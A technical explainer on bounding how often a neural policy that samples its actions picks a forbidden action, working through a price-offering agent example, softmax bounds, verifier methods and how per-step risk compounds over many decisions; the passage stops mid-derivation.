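# Probabilistic verification of commitments made by neural policies that sample their actions

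## What can an agent promise if its actions are drawn at random?

A neural policy is a neural network that maps what an agent observes to a probability distribution over its possible actions. The agent then picks one action at random from that distribution. Many game-playing programs and robot controllers work this way, as do language models, which pick one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Probabilistic verification of such a policy means proving a limit on how often the agent can pick an action it has promised to avoid. It draws on formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, and on reinforcement learning, which is used to train many of these policies by trial and reward.

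A small example shows most of the difficulties. A software agent sells goods and has promised never to offer a price below 85. Its network can choose to offer 80, 100, 110 or 120. The forbidden set F contains the actions the agent has promised not to take, in this case only the offer of 80.

### From scores to an offer

For each offer the network computes a logit, a raw score that can be any real number. The softmax rule turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Before that, a positive number called the temperature, T, divides every logit. With $z_a$ for the logit of action $a$, the probability of $a$ is

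$$p_T(a)=\frac{\exp(z_a/T)}{\sum_b \exp(z_b/T)}$$

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the softmax rule with a temperature T, which is normally 1. A higher T makes the distribution more even.

The logits depend on the input, which is whatever the seller observes before making an offer, such as the buyer's last bid. Suppose someone has shown that, for every input in an agreed domain, the logit of 80 is at most -4, while the logits of 100, 110 and 120 are at least 3, 1 and 0. (How to show this from the network's weights is a separate problem.) The forbidden offer, 80, is most likely when its logit is at its upper limit and the other three are at their lower limits. The calculation for that case at temperature 1 is as follows.

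| Offer | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (forbidden) | -4 | 0.0183 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 3 | 20.0855 | 0.8431 |
| 110 | 1 | 2.7183 | 0.1141 |
| 120 | 0 | 1.0000 | 0.0420 |

The agent can make the draw by laying the four probabilities end to end along a segment of length 1 and picking a point on it uniformly at random. The piece that contains the point determines the offer. If the pieces lie in the order 100, 110, 120, 80, a point at 0.5 gives an offer of 100, and any point above about 0.9992 gives 80. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this to throwing a dart at the segment. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the same lookup and notes that a computer usually gets the point from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output can be treated as random for practical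 purposes.

Temperature changes the lengths of the pieces but not the logits. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent with four candidate tokens, the least likely of which denies the customer's request. That token has probability 0.001 at temperature 0.5, 0.019 at temperature 1 and 0.079 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the action with the highest logit approaches 1, provided there is no tie. The limit is greedy decoding, in which the agent always takes the top action.

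### Why "never" is false

The exponential of a real number is always positive, so for any action with a finite logit, the top of the fraction is positive and the bottom is a finite sum of positive numbers. The action's probability is therefore positive too. Lowering the logit of 80 from -4 to -50 would cut its probability to roughly 8 in 10<sup>24</sup>, which is too small for anyone ever to see the action happen but still greater than zero.

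In *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, Martins and Astudillo (2016) list as a limitation of softmax that its output "always has full support", meaning that no option gets probability zero. They propose a replacement that can give exact zeros. *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (2018) states that softmax puts all its probability on one option only if the scores of the others tend to minus infinity. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) observe that alignment training can make a harmful answer extremely improbable, but that its probability is "rarely exactly zero".

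"This seller never offers 80" is therefore false of the policy as described, at every input and however good the training was. It can be true, and a proof can show, that the probability of offering 80 is at most δ at each decision. The number δ, called the per-step bound, limits the probability of a forbidden action at any single decision, for every input in the stated domain. For the seller at temperature 1, δ is 0.00077, or about one offer in 1,300. An engineer can make the probability exactly zero by deleting the forbidden offer before the draw, but that makes a different policy.

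### Why draw at random at all?

Under greedy decoding, this seller would keep its promise at every input in the domain, because the logit for 80 is always at least 7 lower than the logit for 100. It's fair to ask why anyone would sample instead.

Policies sample their actions partly because of how they are trained. An agent that learns by trial and reward learns only about the actions it tries, so it has to try some that don't currently look best. Researchers track this through the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability across actions. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes training runs of language models in which entropy drops rapidly, which severely weakens exploration and makes the model less likely to find correct solutions. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that developers should monitor and control entropy throughout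 training. The need to explore explains why a trained policy has a spread-out distribution, but not why an operator would keep sampling from it after training.

There are other reasons to choose actions at random. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare random policies to mixed strategies in game theory, where a player randomises among moves, typically so that an opponent cannot predict and exploit them. If a seller always answers the same bid with the same offer, a patient buyer will learn which bids bring out the 100. Bacci and Parker also mention agents that see only part of their situation, for which a random choice can be better than any fixed one. In text generation, Aboulalaâ explains, greedy decoding produces flat prose that falls into loops because each high-probability token shifts the context to favour the same choice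 again.

A safety result for the greedy version of a policy, which always takes its top action, need not hold for the sampled version that operators run. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) trained a policy on a simplified version of Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. They then computed the probability that the player ever collides with an object, using a model checker, a program that works through every reachable state of a model. The probability was 0.0 for the greedy version and 1.0 when the same trained policy sampled its actions. The calculation had no time limit, so even a small recurring chance of collision could add up to certainty. In their two other games, Freeway and Avoidance, the greedy and sampled probabilities agreed to the precision reported. The greedy probability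 alone therefore doesn't show whether sampling will change the result.

### The four parts of a complete claim

A bare figure like 0.00077 is of little use to another party. Whoever makes the claim has to state four more things.

A promise about the seller has to name the set of inputs for which the logit limits hold, because the probability of the same mistake can vary enormously between inputs that look alike to a person. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. For one image of a 2, it may assign probability 10<sup>-6</sup> to "3" and 10<sup>-9</sup> to "7", and for another image of a 2 these probabilities may be reversed. If a buyer sends a message outside the named set, the bound no longer holds.

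The claim must also specify how actions are drawn. The same weights give different distributions at different temperatures, so the claim must include the temperature and any step that removes options before the draw. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a sampled output is reproducible once the generator's state, the model, the input and the computing environment are fixed. An operator who knows the generator's state therefore knows the next offer in advance, and for that operator the probability of an 80 is either 0 or 1. An operator who redraws until a convenient offer comes up isn't sampling from the distribution in the claim, so the bound applies only if the draws are fresh and the operator keeps the first result.

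The horizon, H, is the number of decisions the guarantee covers. Over several decisions, the relevant figure is the violation probability, the chance of at least one forbidden action within the horizon, which is usually larger than the chance of one in a single step.

Last, the claim has to state whether the bound is certain or holds only with some level of confidence.

Bacci and Parker give a suitable formal statement of the problem, which is to determine whether, from every possible starting state, the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps stays at or below a chosen threshold. In one example, a policy controls a car's acceleration behind another vehicle. They prove that, for any start with a gap of 3 to 10 metres and a speed of 26 to 32 metres per second, the probability that the car overruns the one in front within 7 steps is at most 0.031. All the randomness in their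 model comes from the policy's sampling of actions.

For the seller, a full claim with a horizon of one decision reads:

> If the seller runs the network with the examined weights and draws a fresh offer from the full softmax distribution at temperature 1, the probability that this one offer is below 85 is at most 0.00077 for every input in the agreed domain. This bound follows mathematically from the proved limits on the logits.

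A buyer who expects twenty offers needs another number, and an operator who retrains the network needs another proof.

### Proofs, confidence and guesses

Published probabilities of bad behaviour come in three kinds, which are easy to confuse because all are small decimals. A tester might skip the proof, choose one input in the domain and draw 1,000 offers there, none of them 80.

| Kind of result | What stands behind it | For the seller |
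|---|---|---|
| Sound bound | Mathematical certainty, for the model described | At most 0.00077 at every input in the domain |
| Confidence bound | Random samples, and a procedure that errs with at most a stated probability | At most 0.0053 at the tested input, with 99% confidence |
| Estimate | A best guess, which may fall on either side of the truth | 0 at the tested input |

The estimate of zero is certainly wrong, since softmax never gives an output zero probability. The confidence bound comes from the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method for counts of yes-or-no outcomes, which Nazeri and colleagues apply to language models. In one of their examples, the same model and prompt produced no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. Unless some other setting ruled them out, those four answers were also possible at 0.7 but weren't sampled.

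A sound bound can still be imprecise. Bacci and Parker's upper bounds for the car ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the settings of their method. All are correct, but the higher ones are close to useless. It also matters whether a bound is upper or lower. The main contribution of Nazeri and colleagues is a sound lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, which can refute a promise of "at most δ" but can never support one.

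### Random draws and random inputs

"Probabilistic verification" also refers to a different problem, in which the input is random but the network always gives the same output for the same input. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the input and compute a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe. Their test cases include a controller for landing a rocket. This probability is a sensible thing to compute for a machine with noisy sensors, because the noise isn't chosen to make the machine fail.

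Research on language models has a similar split. Nazeri and colleagues argue that earlier estimates of harmful output, made by sampling prompts from datasets, capture the randomness in the choice of prompt but miss the randomness of the model itself. They fix the prompt and study the model's own draws, so each result applies only to that prompt. The seller's claim is stronger because it must hold for the worst input in the domain, with the draw as the only source of randomness.

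The difference matters when the other party has an interest in the outcome. Suppose a greedy seller offers 80 only when a message contains one odd phrase, and one message in 10,000 contains it. Over random messages, the probability of a breach is 0.0001, which is below the sampling seller's bound of 0.00077, but a buyer who discovers the phrase gets an 80 every time. Against the seller that samples, even a buyer who knows the network's weights and picks the most favourable message in the domain has at most a 0.00077 chance of an 80 on any one offer.

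## How is the probability of a forbidden action bounded from the weights?

The seller's bound of 0.00077 depends on limits for its four logits, which the example has so far assumed. Engineers get such limits from a verifier, a program that bounds the logits for every input in a region at once. Testing inputs one by one can't replace it, because a region usually contains too many inputs to run through the network.

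### Limits on the logits

A small policy network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and adds a constant. In many networks it then applies the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer has no ReLU, and its values are the logits.

Interval arithmetic is the way to bound a network's outputs that takes the least computation. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) uses it to introduce the subject. The verifier starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input and carries both through the network, one operation at a time. If x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x - 1 lies between -1 and 1, and after a ReLU the value lies between 0 and 1. This takes little more computation than running the network twice. However,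 the method keeps no record of where an interval came from. Given a value h between 0 and 1, it places h - h between -1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. These errors build up from layer to layer, and the final limits can be correct but too wide to use.

Linear relaxation avoids some of this. For each neuron, the verifier keeps one linear function of earlier values that never exceeds the neuron's output and another that never falls below it, so the two copies of h cancel. If a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive, no straight line fits the function exactly, because it bends at zero. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the area between the lines and the true function the relaxation error. α-CROWN, a variant of the widely used linear relaxation method CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lines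 to tighten the final bounds.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) can find the exact limits for a ReLU network. A MILP solver maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Bacci and Parker give each ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1. If it is 0, the constraints force the neuron's output to equal its weighted sum, and if it is 1, they force the output to be zero and the sum to be zero or less. This is called the big-M encoding because a large constant, M, turns the constraints on and off. The solver searches the region for the input that gives the chosen action its highest logit.

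Solving these problems exactly can take a lot of computation. The policy that drives Bacci and Parker's car has two hidden layers of 64 neurons, so each problem can contain 128 of these switches. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

### From logits to a probability

Write $u_j$ for the upper limit on the logit of the forbidden action and $l_i$ for the lower limit on the logit of each other action. At temperature 1, raising $z_j$ raises the probability of action $j$, and raising any other logit lowers it. The worst case that the limits allow therefore has $z_j$ at its upper limit and every other logit at its lower limit:

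$$p_j=\frac{\exp(z_j)}{\exp(z_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}\exp(z_i)}\;\le\;\frac{\exp(u_j)}{\exp(u_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}\exp(l_i)}$$

With the seller's limits, this gives the familiar 7.7 × 10<sup>-4</sup>.

If several actions are forbidden, the sum of their exponentials at the upper limits replaces $\exp(u_j)$ in both places, and the remaining sum covers only the permitted actions. Bounding each forbidden action separately and adding the bounds is also valid, but it usually gives a larger number because each separate bound puts the other forbidden logits at their lower limits, and a logit can't be at both limits at once.

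*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that no sound method can get a tighter bound than the range bound above from the logit ranges alone. It considers a weighted sum of softmax outputs when each logit can vary independently within its own range. The extreme value always occurs at a corner of the box of allowed logits. With K actions there are 2<sup>K</sup> corners, but after sorting the weights only K + 1 of them need checking. When forbidden actions have weight 1 and permitted actions have weight 0, the sum is the probability of a forbidden action, and the method returns the range bound. A tighter bound therefore requires information about the logits beyond their ranges.

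### What separate ranges leave out

The logits of one network are rarely independent, because they are all weighted sums of the same last hidden layer. Let h be the buyer's last bid, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the domain, and suppose that the logit of 80 is h - 5 and the logit of 100 is h + 3. The first is at most -4 and the second is at least 3, as in the seller's proved limits, so the ranges guarantee a gap of at least 7. But no bid produces both extremes, because the logit of 80 reaches -4 only when h is 1 and the logit of 100 drops to 3 only when h is 0. The actual gap is 8 for every bid.

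To use this, divide the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $\exp(z_j)$. Only differences between logits remain. If $d_i$ is a proved lower limit on $z_i-z_j$, then

$$p_j=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i\neq j}\exp(z_i-z_j)}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i\neq j}\exp(d_i)}$$

The seller's ranges give differences of 7, 5 and 4 for the offers of 100, 110 and 120. Replacing the 7 with the proved difference of 8 gives a bound of 1/(1 + 2981 + 148 + 55), or 3.1 × 10<sup>-4</sup>. Using this extra fact about a single pair of logits cuts the bound by more than half, from about one offer in 1,300 to one in 3,200.

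Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, state the bound in terms of differences. They note that $l_i-u_j$ is always a valid value for $d_i$, but that a verifier may know a better one. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give both the range and difference formulas for attention, the part of a transformer where softmax weights control how much each token draws on the others. All the scores for one token share a factor, and subtracting two scores before bounding them cancels the terms they share.

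Bounding the difference between two logits is the same kind of problem as bounding a single logit. An engineer adds an output to the network that subtracts one logit from the other, then uses the verifier to compute a lower bound on that output. Interval arithmetic also gives a tighter bound if the engineer merges the subtraction into the last layer's weights, so that (h + 3) - (h - 5) simplifies to 8 before h is replaced by an interval.

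Bounding each difference separately can still give a loose result, because the differences may reach their lowest values at different inputs. Suppose a simpler seller can offer only 80, 100 and 110. As the buyer's bid rises across the domain, the lead of 100 over 80 falls steadily from 12 to 8, while the lead of 110 over 80 rises steadily from 8 to 12. The difference bound combines the two lows of 8, which never occur together, and limits the probability of offering 80 to 1.7 × 10<sup>-4</sup>. The true maximum is 2.3 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, reached halfway across the domain, where both leads are 10.

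### The MILP method and a misprint

Bacci and Parker apply these steps to complete policies. For a policy with k actions, they solve 2k MILPs, one to minimise and one to maximise each logit, and then combine the results through softmax. They need both limits because their analysis of whole interactions uses a range of probabilities for every action. A single promise requires fewer MILPs. The seller's range bound needs four (one maximum for the offer of 80 and three minimums for the other offers), and the difference bound needs three.

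Their printed formula for the upper bound contains what is probably a slip. For action $j$, it applies softmax to a list that has the upper limit $x_{ub,j}$ in position $j$ and $1-x_{lb,i}$ in every other position. The derivation calls for the lower limit itself:

$$p_j\le\frac{\exp(x_{ub,j})}{\exp(x_{ub,j})+\sum_{i\neq j}\exp(x_{lb,i})}$$

The printed version can't be right. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves softmax probabilities unchanged, so it should leave the bound unchanged too. But with $1-x_{lb,i}$ the bound changes, because a positive constant raises the forbidden logit and lowers the other entries.

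For the seller, the printed formula gives a bound that is too high but still valid. It replaces the permitted actions' limits of 3, 1 and 0 with -2, 0 and 1 and gives 0.0047, about six times the correct bound. In other cases, the formula's bound can be too low. If there is one forbidden action with a logit of at most 0 and one permitted action with a logit of at least -3, the forbidden action's probability can be as high as 0.95, but the printed formula gives an upper bound of 0.018.

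The slip doesn't affect the method's logic, because the main theorem requires only valid probability bounds, which can come from any source. But it matters to anyone who implements the formula from the paper. The published figures for the car and the other tasks are sound only if Bacci and Parker's code used the correct form.

### Bounds that follow the curve

The range and difference bounds each give one number for a whole region. Sometimes a verifier needs a function of the logits that stays above, or below, the softmax probability throughout the region. This happens when the network has more layers after the softmax, or when a single number would discard known facts, such as that two leads always add up to 20.

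For an optimiser to work reliably with such functions, the upper bound should be concave (dome-shaped) and the lower bound convex (bowl-shaped), since then it can't get stuck at a false optimum. Earlier work on transformers used straight lines. It split softmax into a sum of exponentials followed by a reciprocal and replaced each step with linear bounds, adding error both times. Wei and colleagues keep the original curve wherever it already has the right shape. They also derive a second set of bounds from the logarithm of the probability,

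$$\log p_j=-\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq j}\exp(z_i-z_j)\Big),$$

which is a concave function of the logits. Getting back from $\log p_j$ to $p_j$ takes an exponential, which curves the wrong way for an upper bound. They therefore replace it with the straight chord between its end points. If the constant bounds already place the probability between $\underline p$ and $\overline p$, the result is

$$p_j\le\underline p+(\overline p-\underline p)\,\frac{\log p_j-\log\underline p}{\log\overline p-\log\underline p}$$

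with the concave formula standing in for $\log p_j$. Wei and colleagues prove that this upper bound is never looser than the one from their improved exponential-and-reciprocal split, which in turn is never looser than the old linear one.

In the three-offer example, an optimiser constrained to leads that add up to 20 gets 8.5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> from this formula, half the difference bound. For a single forbidden action, the optimiser can maximise $\log p_j$ directly instead of using the chord, because $\log p_j$ is concave. This gives the true worst case of 2.3 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. Direct maximisation fails for a forbidden set with several actions, because the logarithm of a sum of probabilities needn't be concave. The verifier can instead add up the chord bounds for the individual actions.

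For the small probabilities that matter to a commitment, an elaborate relaxation can be much looser than a one-line formula. In Wei and colleagues' tests on synthetic logits, when the output was an unlikely one, the old linear upper bound was on average at least ten times further from the true value than the constant bound from differences. The bound based on the logarithm had about half the average gap of the bound based on exponentials and reciprocals.

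The new bounds were also tested on complete networks, using flat tangent versions that fit into existing tools. For a medium-sized attention network that reads handwritten digits, the share of test images whose classification could be proved rose from 30.0% to 71.6% when each pixel could change by up to 5/256 of its range. Gains were small for a transformer that judges film reviews, at most about two percentage points. In a separate experiment, the full curved bounds took about 92 seconds per digit image, compared with 11 for the linear ones, though with a general-purpose solver not tuned for the task.

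### Splitting the region

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can cut the region into pieces and bound each piece separately. The largest of the results holds for the whole region. Go back to the seller whose logits for 80 and 100 are h - 5 and h + 3, and suppose that the verifier has only separate ranges to work with. Cutting the range of h into equal pieces narrows the ranges in each piece:

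| Pieces | Proved gap between 100 and 80 | Bound on the probability of an 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7.7 × 10<sup>-4</sup> |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5.0 × 10<sup>-4</sup> |
| 4 | 7.75 | 4.0 × 10<sup>-4</sup> |
| 16 | 7.94 | 3.3 × 10<sup>-4</sup> |
| Difference bound, no cuts | 8 | 3.1 × 10<sup>-4</sup> |

Splitting into sixteen pieces still does slightly worse than a single subtraction. But splitting works even when it isn't clear which terms would cancel, and it also reduces the errors that arise earlier in the network.

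In branch and bound, the verifier bounds a piece, sets it aside if the bound meets the target, and otherwise splits it and tries again. Splitting along the inputs works well when there are few of them, but with ten inputs, one split along each already makes 1,024 pieces. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* therefore splits on neurons instead. In one branch, a ReLU's input is taken to be positive, and in the other, negative, so the neuron is exactly linear in each branch and adds no relaxation error. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search tree that still grows exponentially, which verifiers try to contain by tightening their bounds after every split.

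Bacci and Parker split a region into pieces until no action's probability can vary by more than a chosen amount within a piece. To save time, they first sample 1,000 points from each piece. If the sampled probabilities vary too much, they split the piece without solving any MILPs. They choose the cut that best separates points with high and low probabilities. Allowing less variation makes the analysis slower. In one configuration for the car, lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.33 raised the number of pieces from 2,662 to 7,609 and the running time of the whole multi-step analysis from 52 minutes to 152.

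### What verifiers do with softmax in 2026

Most tools for verifying classifiers leave out the softmax at the output. Softmax preserves order, so a proof that one logit always exceeds another also shows which class has the higher probability. A promise about a sampled action requires an actual probability, but the difference bound lets an engineer use the same tools. They routinely answer linear questions about logits, such as whether the logit of 80 ever comes within 8 of the logit of 100, and the softmax step then takes one line of arithmetic.

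Softmax inside a network is harder to avoid. An annual competition shows the state of the art in neural network verifiers. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and handles transformers. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. PyRAT, which explicitly supports softmax, came third.

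One of the 2026 benchmarks consists of two image transformers with softmax in their attention layers. Its designers shrank the models to between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters to make verification feasible. The task is to show that the predicted class stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 1/255, so even this benchmark doesn't require the probability of a class. An engineer could pose a query about class probabilities by adding softmax as the network's last layer. The competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, also allows nonlinear operations, although some tools fell back on the older version for constructs they couldn't handle.

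Outside the competition, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added their exact corner search to a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small attention networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. At one level of pixel change, the share of correctly classified images with a proof rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Their solver is exact when each score has its own separate range, but those ranges can still be far too wide.

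Zhang and colleagues work with larger models. For GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, they allow small changes to the numbers that represent the input text and certify that the most likely next token stays the most likely. Certification succeeded for 92% of 50 samples at one size of change and for 40% at twice that size. The paper calls these certificates sound, but two quantities in the calculation are estimated from random perturbations and multiplied by a safety factor. Searches found no counterexample, but applying a safety factor to a sampled estimate doesn't prove the bound, so these certificates don't meet the needs of a buyer who wants a sound one.

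A similar problem arises in the competition, where one entry, SobolBox, looks for violations by sampling and optimisation and can report a property as proved when it finds none. Its author describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers discourage false answers by deducting 150 points for each, compared with the 10 awarded for a correct one. They also include benchmarks designed to expose faulty verifiers.

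Rounding is a subtler gap, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a result very close to the limit can change with the software that runs the network. If rounding moves each of the seller's logits by at most η, the probability of an 80 grows by a factor of at most exp(2η) at temperature 1. An η of 0.0001 raises the bound by 0.02%, which leaves it at 0.00077 to two significant figures. An engineer would still need to prove the limit on η for the machine that runs the seller.

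### When the input is random

All these bounds hold at the worst input in the region. If the inputs follow a known probability distribution, an engineer may instead want the probability, averaged over those inputs, that a network's output breaks a rule. Boetius and colleagues use branch and bound to compute sound bounds on this probability.

The algorithm by Boetius and colleagues begins with the whole input space as one box and the trivial probability bounds 0 and 1. In each round, it picks the boxes with the most probability and computes limits on the network's output in each. It adds a box's probability to the lower bound if these limits show that every input in the box breaks the rule, and subtracts it from the upper bound if they show that every input obeys the rule. It then splits the undecided boxes and continues. The true probability lies between the two bounds after every round,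 so a user can stop at any time and still have a valid result. Boetius and colleagues also prove that the bounds converge to the true probability under mild conditions, one of which is that inputs exactly on the borderline have probability zero.

One test of the algorithm used ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for crewless aircraft, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. For one network, the algorithm bounded the share of inputs that violate a safety property between 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, and between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. An older tool took 8 hours and 46 minutes to find the exact figure, 1.43%. Another experiment measured how often small disturbances lead to each possible output. The algorithm took a mean of 21 seconds per problem, compared with a reported 33 minutes for an earlier method on better hardware.

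The number of inputs limits the method more than the number of neurons does. On fairness problems built from US census data, the algorithm handled up to seven input variables in under 30 minutes but took more than an hour with eight. On the problem with four variables, increasing a single layer from 10 neurons to 10,000 had little effect on the running time. Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks performed no better at this task, so they may not have had more complicated decision boundaries.

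Unlike the seller, these networks always give the same output for the same input. The formulation seems general enough to cover a seller that samples, although Boetius and colleagues don't try this. The random point that selects the offer would become another input, uniform between 0 and 1, and the rule would be broken when the point falls in the part of the segment that belongs to 80. The algorithm would then bound the chance of an offer of 80, averaged over all buyers. Precision would be a serious obstacle, since the bounds for the ACAS Xu network were still 0.63 percentage points apart after an hour, about eight times the seller's worst-case bound of 0.077%.

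## Why does a small risk per step grow over a long interaction?

A buyer who expects twenty offers wants to know the chance that at least one of them will be 80. The seller's per-step bound of 0.00077 is enough to bound this chance, as long as it holds after every history the negotiation can produce. A history consists of the buyer's messages, the seller's earlier offers and whatever else the network observes before an offer.

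### The product bound and the union bound

Let $S_t$ be the event that the first $t$ offers are all permitted. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of getting through $H$ offers without a violation is

$$P(S_H)=\prod_{t=1}^{H}P(S_t\mid S_{t-1}),$$

where $S_0$ is certain. Each factor equals 1 minus the chance that offer $t$ is forbidden, given that no earlier offer was. That chance is an average over all the violation-free histories that could have led up to offer $t$. If the risk is at most δ after each of them, the average is at most δ too, and each factor is at least 1 - δ. Therefore

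$$P(\text{violation within }H)\;\le\;1-(1-\delta)^H\;\le\;H\delta.$$

The middle expression is the product bound and Hδ is the union bound. The union bound is larger because it counts an interaction with two violations twice.

| Offers | Product bound | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077% | 0.077% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 7.4% | 7.7% |
| 900 | 50% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 99.95% | over 100% |

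Both bounds are upper limits on the total risk. A seller whose logits take their worst permitted values after every history reaches the product bound exactly, and any other seller has a lower risk. When Hδ is small, the two bounds are nearly equal, so multiplying H by δ is enough for most purposes.

The proof allows the rounds to depend on each other. The buyer can choose each message based on every earlier offer, and the seller can remember the whole conversation. But the risk has to stay at or below δ after each violation-free history, and a careless operator can break that condition without changing the network. Suppose the operator draws one random point at the start and reuses it for every offer, while the slice of the segment that belongs to 80 moves to a new place each round. Each offer, taken alone, still has a chance δ of being 80. But because the slices never overlap, the chance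 of a violation in 1,000 offers is exactly 1,000δ, or 77%, above the product bound of 54%. After 999 clean offers, the risk on the next one is 0.33%, more than four times δ. The union bound still holds because it depends only on the chance of a violation in each offer taken alone.

### Why an average is not enough

Suppose an agent can be in any of 100 states. In 99 of them the risk per decision is 10<sup>-6</sup>, and in the last it is 10<sup>-2</sup>. The average risk is about 10<sup>-4</sup>, which would give a violation probability of about 1% over 100 rounds. But a counterpart who finds the bad state and keeps the agent there raises that probability to 1 - 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. The only valid δ for this agent is 10<sup>-2</sup>, the risk in its worst state.

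One bad state barely changes an average over a hundred states, so the average doesn't reveal it, and a test on randomly chosen states could easily miss it. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about averages over tokens, for transformers that copy strings of bits under greedy decoding. If such a model confidently copies every beginning of some endless string, then at every sufficient length there is another string that it copies wrongly, with almost the same average surprise per token as on the string it copies correctly. In their experiments, the two strings were a row of zeros and the same row with a 1 at the end. The averages are close because one wrong bit has little effect on the average over a long string.

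### How much margin a longer horizon takes

The union bound can also be run backwards, from a total risk that the parties will tolerate to the logit margin that the network must have. Write ε for the tolerated violation probability over the whole horizon, and suppose that every forbidden logit is at least m below the highest permitted one. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the exponential of that highest logit shows that the risk at one decision is at most |F|exp(-m/T), where |F| is the number of forbidden actions. Over H decisions the total is at most H times this, so it stays within ε if

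$$m\;\ge\;T\ln\frac{|F|\,H}{\varepsilon}.$$

The seller has one forbidden offer, a temperature of 1 and a proved margin of 7. To keep the total risk within 1%, it would need the following.

| Offers covered | Margin needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.4 |

At temperature 1, a tenfold longer horizon requires only 2.3 more units of margin, because the probability of a forbidden action falls exponentially as the margin grows. Making ε ten times smaller or the forbidden set ten times larger requires the same increase. The formula slightly overestimates the margin needed because it ignores all permitted actions except the best one.

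This helps anyone designing a policy to keep a commitment, but the margin has to be proved at every input in the domain. If the verifier's relaxation error is 2 units, a true margin of 18.4 can be proved only as 16.4, and the bound on the risk rises by a factor of about seven.

### Tokens and copies

H counts random draws, which may far outnumber offers. If a language model negotiates over twenty messages of 200 tokens each, it makes 4,000 draws. Veličković and colleagues use the union bound to show that if a model gives each correct bit a probability of at least 1 - γ, the chance of any error in copying N bits is at most Nγ. If a single forbidden token were enough to break the seller's promise, limiting the risk to 1% over the 4,000 draws would require a margin of 12.9 instead of 7.6. A larger vocabulary usually means more forbidden tokens, and a hundred of them would add another 4.6 to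 the margin.

Running more copies of a policy increases the number of draws, just as a longer interaction does. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies of the seller, each of which makes twenty offers to its own buyer. Each buyer's risk of receiving a forbidden offer is still at most 1.5%. But the expected number of forbidden offers across all the copies can be as high as 15, and the product bound on the probability of at least one is too close to 1 to be informative. A certificate that is good enough for a buyer can therefore be useless to the operator, who is concerned with every copy. Keeping the probability of even one forbidden offer across all the copies to 1% would take a margin of 14.5.

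The risk also depends on whether the copies draw their random numbers independently. If they all start from the same state of the random number generator and receive the same messages, they make identical offers. The chance of any forbidden offer is then at most 1.5%, but if one copy offers 80, all 1,000 do. The expected number of forbidden offers is the same in both arrangements, but an insurer who could absorb fifteen separate losses might not survive a thousand at once.

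### A promise with no end date

With logits that stay within fixed limits, no margin is large enough for a promise that lasts forever. Suppose the agent has K actions, every logit lies between -B and B, and at least one forbidden action is available at every decision. In the softmax fraction for that action, the top is at least exp(-B/T) and the bottom is at most K exp(B/T). Its probability is therefore never below

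$$c=\frac{\exp(-2B/T)}{K}.$$

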